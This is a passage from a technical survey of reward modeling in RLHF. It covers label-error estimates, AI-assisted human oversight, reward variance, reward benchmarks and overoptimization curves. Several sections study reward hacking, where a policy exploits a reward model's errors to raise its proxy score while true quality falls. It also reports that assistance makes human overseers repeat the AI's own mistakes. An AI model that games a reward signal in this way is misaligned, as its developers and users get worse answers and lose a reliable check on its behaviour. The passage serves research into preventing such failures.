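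They then gave people help from the AI model on the difficult sentences and varied what people saw. Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right without lowering it where the model was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used votes from people who had seen only the evidence. Once the same pool of raters had become more practiced, their unassisted accuracy reached 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

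*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, reported less encouraging results. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

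None of the methods they tried came close to that. Across 260 ways of choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using only the better source, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each setup after seeing the test results.

Assistance also made human errors more like AI errors. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all questions that both Sonnet and the people got wrong rose from 22% to almost 28%. A second method, in which Gemini split the task into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but caused a similar drop on the questions Gemini got wrong.

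Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of assistance. They also did not test the evidence-only help that had worked best in the earlier study. Still, their result shows why label accuracy alone is not enough to judge an overseer. If assisted people mostly repeat the assistant's mistakes, those mistakes form a consistent pattern in the reward model's training data. A policy built from a model similar to the assistant might be especially likely to make the same mistakes, and its training would then reward them.

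### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Developers who use public preference datasets rarely know how accurate the labels are. Pan and colleagues estimated error rates for five of them with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a trained model's confident predictions. The last column of this table shows what the $(1-2e)^2$ formula gives for their estimates if every flagged label is treated as a random flip on a close pair.

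| Dataset | Source of judgments | Estimated error rate | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | 1.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 1.3 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | 21 |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | about 500 |

The two highest figures are hard to take literally. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, were random flips, even a perfect predictor could match only 61% of them. Yet in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o matched human labels from that dataset 74.7% of the time. The two teams may have used different selections of the data, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that the method of Pan and colleagues scores answers one at a time, so a poor answer chosen over an even worse one can look mislabeled.

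The low figures are no more reassuring, because Cleanlab can only find labels that break a pattern. If annotators consistently preferred confident wrong answers, a model trained on their labels would learn the same preference and agree with them, so Cleanlab would flag few of the labels. An estimate of 1.4% therefore means that the labels are predictable, but they could still contain a large systematic error.

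Another method starts from how often two people agree. If each makes independent random errors at rate $e$ on pairs with a definite right answer, they agree with probability $A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Rearranging gives

$$(1-2e)^2 = 2A - 1$$

so the agreement rate directly yields the information left in each label. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed 66.9% of the time. This would imply an error rate of 21% and a threefold cost in labels. Agreement can be lower still. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), one person's ranking matched the combined ranking of three others in 62.7% of cases.

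People can disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF comparisons by hand. They attributed only 2% of the disagreements between annotators to plain mislabeling. In 28% the question was highly subjective, in 29% people valued different things, and in 37% they set different thresholds for the same criterion. The original annotators also had to choose even when both answers were harmful or wrong, so they may have picked at random. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding the options "both are good" and "both are bad".

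*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors in training, but treats genuine disagreement as uncertainty, which its reward model expresses as a probability distribution over scores. A developer who counts all disagreement as error will overestimate the error rate. Shared mistakes lower the estimate, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

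Having the same person judge a pair twice reveals slips and unstable opinions without mixing in differences in taste between people, and it adds little work if the developer repeats only a small share of pairs. It cannot reveal a stable bias or a consistent reading of "helpful" that the designers did not intend. To find such systematic errors, the developer needs to check the labels against something more reliable, such as judgments from experts with more time, examples with planted mistakes, or tasks with checkable answers.

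### More labels or better ones

In the running example, 6,700 hours are enough for 20,000 labels that take 20 minutes each or 80,000 that take five. Suppose all errors are random and affect 10% of the slow labels and 25% of the quick ones. On close pairs, the slow labels are then worth $20{,}000 \times 0.64 = 12{,}800$ error-free labels, and the quick ones $80{,}000 \times 0.25 = 20{,}000$. Even perfect slow labels would only match the quick ones. The quick labels also cover four times as many answers, which helps the reward model generalize. Slow labels are better if rushing causes many more errors. If 40% of the quick labels were wrong, all 80,000 would be worth only 3,200 error-free labels.

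For the same reason, a developer whose labels contain random errors should usually label new pairs instead of collecting several votes on each one. With an error rate of 25%, the majority vote of three people is wrong 16% of the time and is worth 0.47 of an error-free label. Three labels on different pairs are together worth 0.75 of one.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct systematic errors. If overseers can't find a buried mistake in five minutes, 80,000 quick labels will teach the reward model to ignore buried mistakes. The developer has to pay for more time, a better critic or more expert overseers, at least for the answers where such mistakes occur.

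An audit can show whether the developer needs more labels, because the errors are spread evenly over all kinds of answers, or better labels, because the errors cluster in some kinds. If experts judge 400 randomly chosen pairs again, they can estimate an error rate of 20% to within about four percentage points. At two hours per pair, this would take 800 hours, or 12% of the budget in the example. The developer can then check whether the errors cluster in answers that are long, confident or technical, or in those where the AI assistant was wrong.

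Automatic cleaning is cheaper but can remove the most valuable labels. When a critic exposes a subtle mistake, the overseer marks down an answer that a weaker model would rate as good. A program that flags labels that differ from the weaker model's predictions may treat the overseer's judgment as an error. Sending the flagged pairs back to an overseer is safer than deleting them.

Xu and colleagues tested a mixture of cheap labels from GPT-4o and careful labels from humans. GPT-4o labeled all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels identified the pairs whose labels fitted its learned pattern worst. Humans then relabeled many of these pairs, and the process repeated over several rounds. With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF data, the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences reached 89.6%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely improved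 on GPT-4o's labels alone.

Targeted human labels also improved the policy. Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on AI labels alone won 49.2% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% when human labels were added at random and 58.1% when they were targeted. Human labels for the entire dataset gave only 55.7%, which the researchers attribute to noise that their selection had filtered out. The order was the same on Reddit summaries, but the differences were smaller, with 62.3% for targeted labels and 60.2% for human labels on the entire dataset. The method selects labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so if GPT-4o had made the same mistake everywhere, few of those labels would have gone to a person.

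## Training the reward model and checking what it learned

Relabeling doesn't fix every error, so the developer has to train a reward model on some wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how easily wrong labels go unnoticed and how much damage they do.

### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. Each person judged 20 pairs and justified ten of the choices on a page that showed only the selected answer. For four of these ten, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the person's choice. People noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

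Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. The result suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar answers are weak, and that asking overseers to review their recorded choices later would catch few recording errors. However, the page made the swaps hard to spot, since it never showed both answers together. The result also doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because people's original clicks recorded what they had chosen.

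Language models had a related weakness. Wu told 15 of them, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the conversation contained only its verdict and not its reasoning. Open pressure was far more effective than the false claim: when Wu stated the models' choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time.

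Wu then trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. For the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance only when 50% of the labels were reversed.

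The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. Much of this drop may be a change of scale, since random flips compress the scores, though Wu treats the margin as the strength of the reward signal. In a reward model that fits the flipped labels perfectly, a gap of 2.7 points halves at a flip rate of 16%, and a very small gap halves at 25%. A developer could undo much of this compression by multiplying all the scores by a constant.

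A change in the ranking is harder to repair and may not show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model chose differently on 11% of the test pairs than the same model trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably appear between any two training runs.

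Label errors on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while errors on clear pairs left it largely intact. Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins in one run and the 30% with the largest margins in another. After the close pairs were reversed, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the same model trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were reversed and 20% after a random 30% were reversed.

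This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which random flips removed more information from clear pairs than from close ones, but Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which is a systematic error for that kind of pair. Random mistakes on close pairs are less harmful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated overseers with the Bradley–Terry formula, so they too made most of their mistakes on close pairs. Although 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, the results followed the same scaling trend, with a slightly looser fit.

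A critic helps most on pairs where a hidden flaw makes one answer worse. If unaided overseers consistently prefer the worse answer in those pairs, their mistakes resemble Wu's targeted reversals more than random noise. Correcting even a modest share of the labels could then improve the reward model a great deal.

Wu also tested the reward models in best-of-n sampling. For each of 200 prompts, a small Gemma model generated 64 answers, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the model trained on unaltered labels scored the selected answer. When that model also made the selection, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and there was no gain at 50%. This is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which answer is better.

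The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of samples. This would happen whatever the scores measured, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight. A rising proxy reward is therefore no evidence that the reward model works. Wu's test used Wu's own clean reward model as the gold standard, so it measures how far the corrupted models departed from that model but cannot detect mistakes they shared with it.

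### Recording the strength of a preference

Overseers can also record how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". The model learns thresholds that sort the difference between two answers' scores into these levels. On RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, it ranked 282 pairs wrongly, while a reward model trained only on which answer was better ranked 433 wrongly.

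When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels with random levels, the average RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. On another benchmark, replacing a quarter made no difference. A random level reverses a preference only about three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of them, which is the figure to compare with Wu's rates.

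They also moved labels up or down by one level, and even when they moved every label, the score was 84.6%. They call this systematic noise, although they chose the direction at random each time. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The experiment did not test the kind of error made by an overseer who always leans toward confident answers.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

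A developer who knows the rate of random flips, $e$, can correct the training loss. Let $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ be the ordinary loss on a recorded label and $\mathcal{L}_{-}$ the loss with winner and loser exchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the following correction for DPO, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{+} - e\,\mathcal{L}_{-}}{1-2e}$$

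With 10% flips, the corrected loss is $1.125\,\mathcal{L}_{+} - 0.125\,\mathcal{L}_{-}$. Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the correct labels, so the scores are no longer compressed. The correction cannot restore the information the flips destroyed.

The corrected loss can also encourage memorization. If $d$ is the recorded winner's lead in score, then $\mathcal{L}_{-} = \mathcal{L}_{+} + d$, and the corrected loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{+} - e\,d/(1-2e)$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows. A model large enough to fit every label separately can lower this loss without limit by widening all the leads, so the developer has to stop training early or penalize large scores.

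Label smoothing, a more cautious alternative, uses the loss $(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{+} + e\,\mathcal{L}_{-}$, which treats every label as having a chance $e$ of being wrong. For a single label, this loss is lowest at a lead of $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, or 2.2 points when $e$ is 10%, and a larger lead increases it. Smoothing limits the damage from memorized mistakes but compresses the scores further.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compared such methods in DPO, where the policy itself implies a reward. With the standard loss, accuracy dropped quickly as the share of flipped labels grew. Robust losses slowed the decline, and a method that estimated a separate flip probability for each pair did best. Its estimates captured a link between flips and answer length. But the researchers generated these flips themselves, so the test does not show whether the method can tell real overseers' shared mistakes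 from their preferences.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak check

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on labeled pairs that the developer kept out of training. Those labels contain errors too. If the model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$ and the held-out labels have independent random errors at rate $e$, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

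If 20% of the test labels are wrong, measured accuracy rises only from 68% to 74% when true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Errors in the HH-RLHF test labels may therefore have made the drops in Wu's experiment look smaller than they were. A systematic error shared by the training and test labels distorts the comparison further, because a reward model that has learned the error will score higher than one that has not.

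Held-out accuracy would be an incomplete measure even if all the labels were correct. It does not depend on how far apart the scores are, and it is measured on answers that may be unlike those the policy later writes.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the size of the differences. They define accuracy on a question $x$ as the probability that the reward model orders two answers as the true reward does:

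$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = P\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r^{*}(x,y)-r^{*}(x,y'))\big]$$

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over answers that the policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model can have perfect accuracy even when its scores have almost no variance. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and the reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.99. The ranking is correct, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises the good answer's share only from 50% to 52.5%.

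Low variance also slows training. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below, so when all the likely answers score about the same, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which prevents the updates from growing quickly once training has begun.

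A perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training than a very inaccurate one. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct an accurate model that gives the likely answers nearly equal scores, so progress takes arbitrarily long. They also construct a model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. Training against this model quickly makes the good answer common. The proof covers a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. It also uses the true reward to decide which answer gets the high score, so it doesn't show how to build a reward model in practice.

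A developer can raise the variance by multiplying every score by ten, but in RLHF this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance if it separates terrible answers from excellent ones but gives nearly equal scores to everything the current policy writes.

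In the main experiment, a strong reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true reward and labeled the training pairs. The starting policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers trained five reward models and varied how many questions had on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of answers from the starting policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback and contained answers from other models. The researchers also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, to get a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance.

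| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
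| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Early in training, a learned reward model did better than ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM scored the policies. After one pass through the questions, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, which helps explain the negative correlation with accuracy.

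Accuracy still matters in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a separate experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but did not produce larger gains in true reward. The best reward model also differed across starting policies. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

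The table also shows that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. A developer who relied on UltraFeedback accuracy would have chosen the reward model trained without on-policy pairs, which was the least accurate of the five on the answers it would have to score during training. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models with this pattern of accuracy work poorly for training policies and tend to cause reward hacking.

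*ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models to learn from the strength of preferences. In simulated robot control, these models were barely more accurate than standard ones, with differences mostly within the margin of error, but they led to better performance after reinforcement learning. The paper suggests this was because the size of their rewards was more useful for learning.

### Equally accurate reward models can disagree

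Many scoring rules fit the same labels, and held-out accuracy often doesn't distinguish them. Researchers call this underspecification. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured it in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

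The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different summaries more than half the time. The same was true for an assistant's answers, and at every model size.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several of the 16 may be about equally good. But much of it seems not to be, since each reward model scored its own picks far higher than models with other pretraining seeds did. Models that shared its pretraining seed also scored those picks higher than the others did, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors.

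Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries at intervals during RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement declined as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. The policy had adapted to the particular model scoring it. A held-out test before training would have shown 25 equally good reward models, with no sign that they would lead to different policies.

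More accurate labels might not solve this, because a critic that corrects the labels on existing pairs adds no information about the unusual answers a policy may later produce.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, math and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it will be.

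Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests under best-of-n sampling, in which each model picked the best of 16 answers.

Prediction was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

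| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, mixed data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B, mixed data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B, data for other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B, trained at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking among 16 answers, but PPO training against it barely improved the policy. Another reward model, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, gave almost the best result after PPO. The main difference was the model each one started from. Reward models built on the same family as the policy worked well if their training prompts also resembled those in PPO. Among the nine that met both conditions and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark, scores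 after PPO ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7.

The benchmark could therefore identify very poor reward models but not rank the good ones. Malik and colleagues found similar results with other benchmarks. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from the policy's own family, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. They used nine popular reward models to rank answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a separate version of it with DPO on each reward model's rankings. They put the nine versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. The original model rated 1178, and the best trained version 1216. Four of the nine versions rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than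 the original. The lowest-rated version was trained with by far the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted these ratings. The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes from the same website, and they report that their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, had a 77% correlation with the final ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest prompt categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

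These results do not show that accuracy is a reliable guide in general. With nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95 when the measured value is 0.77, and the researchers had compared many measurements. They had also selected reward models that scored well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation for that benchmark to explain. Their version of DPO used a fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the reward models never had to score the unfamiliar answers that appear during longer training. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, the very worst reward models had the lowest scores on this benchmark, but the scores did not identify those that did poorly after starting from a different model family or training on other prompts.

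### Labels that the reward model does not learn

A reward model can disagree even with the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on HH-RLHF. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so it still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of its training pairs. In 18% of all pairs, it disagreed with the label both before and after training, and in the other 8% it agreed before training but not after.

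The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of each answer. It rated both answers the same in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. The human labels may therefore be mistaken in many of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues note that the two models may instead judge helpfulness by similar standards that differ from people's.

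The same pattern would be worrying on pairs where a critic had exposed a subtle flaw. If the reward model keeps disagreeing with those labels, it has failed to learn what the developer needed the overseer to find. This failure would hardly change overall accuracy if such pairs were rare.

Revel and colleagues also related the reward model's scores to 19 features of the text to estimate which ones it had learned to reward. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise similar features, but after training it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. When another model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different style while keeping their meaning, agreement with the human labels dropped by three points, partly because the reward model was sensitive to a positive tone.

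### Checks before policy training

No single number can show that a reward model is ready, but a developer can look for the main problems at modest cost:

- Have overseers compare pairs of answers from the policy that is about to be trained, with the same time and critic as for the original labels. In the running example, 400 such pairs would take 133 hours, or 2% of the labeling budget, and would measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 4.5 points. Answers picked by best-of-n give an early look at what optimization will favor.
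- Measure accuracy separately on pairs where the critic changed the overseer's verdict. This requires some labels from before and after the overseer saw the critique.
- Sample several answers to each question from the policy and look at the spread of their scores, after putting the candidate reward models on a common scale. If the scores barely differ on questions where overseers see clear differences, training will be slow.
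- Score the policy's best-rated answers with another reward model that had different pretraining. A large drop points to errors peculiar to the original model, though agreement proves little if both learned from the same biased labels.
- Edit answers to change only their length, tone or confidence, or plant a mistake in a sound answer, and see whether the score moves as it should.

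## Choosing how hard to optimize against the reward model

A reward model can pass all of these checks and still overrate answers that the policy has not yet learned to write, so the developer also has to decide when to stop optimizing. To find the best stopping point, the developer would have to track the true reward throughout training, which takes many human comparisons at every step.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

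Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. For each pair of answers from the starting policy, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They produced 100,000 labels this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

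One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently judges riddles imperfectly, but in this experiment its score is the truth by definition. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

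### Where the gold reward peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and $b$ describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training.

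The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, which gives

$$d^{*} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^{*} = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.16$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain there is 1.0. The curve is very flat around this point:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
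| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

A developer with these coefficients could stop at 150 samples and lose only 4% of the possible gain. The gain would not fall back to zero until $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n therefore needs too much compute to reach the worst overoptimization in practice.

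For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R^{*} = b\,e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.24$, chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.08 when $d = 4.5$ ($d^2 = 20$ nats). The peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$, so reducing $b$ by 10% moves it to 35 nats. A developer therefore can't expect to calculate the right stopping point from rough estimates of the coefficients.

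The gain returns to zero at $e$ times the best distance. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance $d$ grows roughly linearly. Training for about 2.7 times the best number of steps would then erase the gain, which could easily happen by accident.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than the other method, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, where reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

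### Reward-model size, labels and policy size

Larger reward models allowed more optimization. With 90,000 labels and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew, which makes the formula's peak later and higher.

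More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same labels made little difference. Test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 labels and 0.684 after four passes, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different labels gave 0.655. There is also weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss stand up to optimization equally well, whether they reach that loss through more parameters or more labels.

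Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

### Why the curve turns down

The reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the labeled answers, and optimization selects the unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. Independent, well-behaved noise of any size would only slow the improvement, so the observed decline shows that the errors are of a different kind. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the reward model's behavior outside its training data, for example when it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Under this explanation, the features that inflate the score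 also make the answer worse.

Reward model errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to an ordinary answer with a large positive error, because such errors are much more common than exceptional answers.

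### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail to do this if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose the starting policy gives an answer that the reward model overrates by more than $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If training raises their frequency to 1%, the average score rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the policy answers almost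 exactly as before nearly all the time, so the true reward barely changes. If the probability of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

By the theorem, if the errors are heavy-tailed, then for any desired proxy reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that reward at that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the starting policy in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Training may not find these policies, since other policies can also earn a high score.

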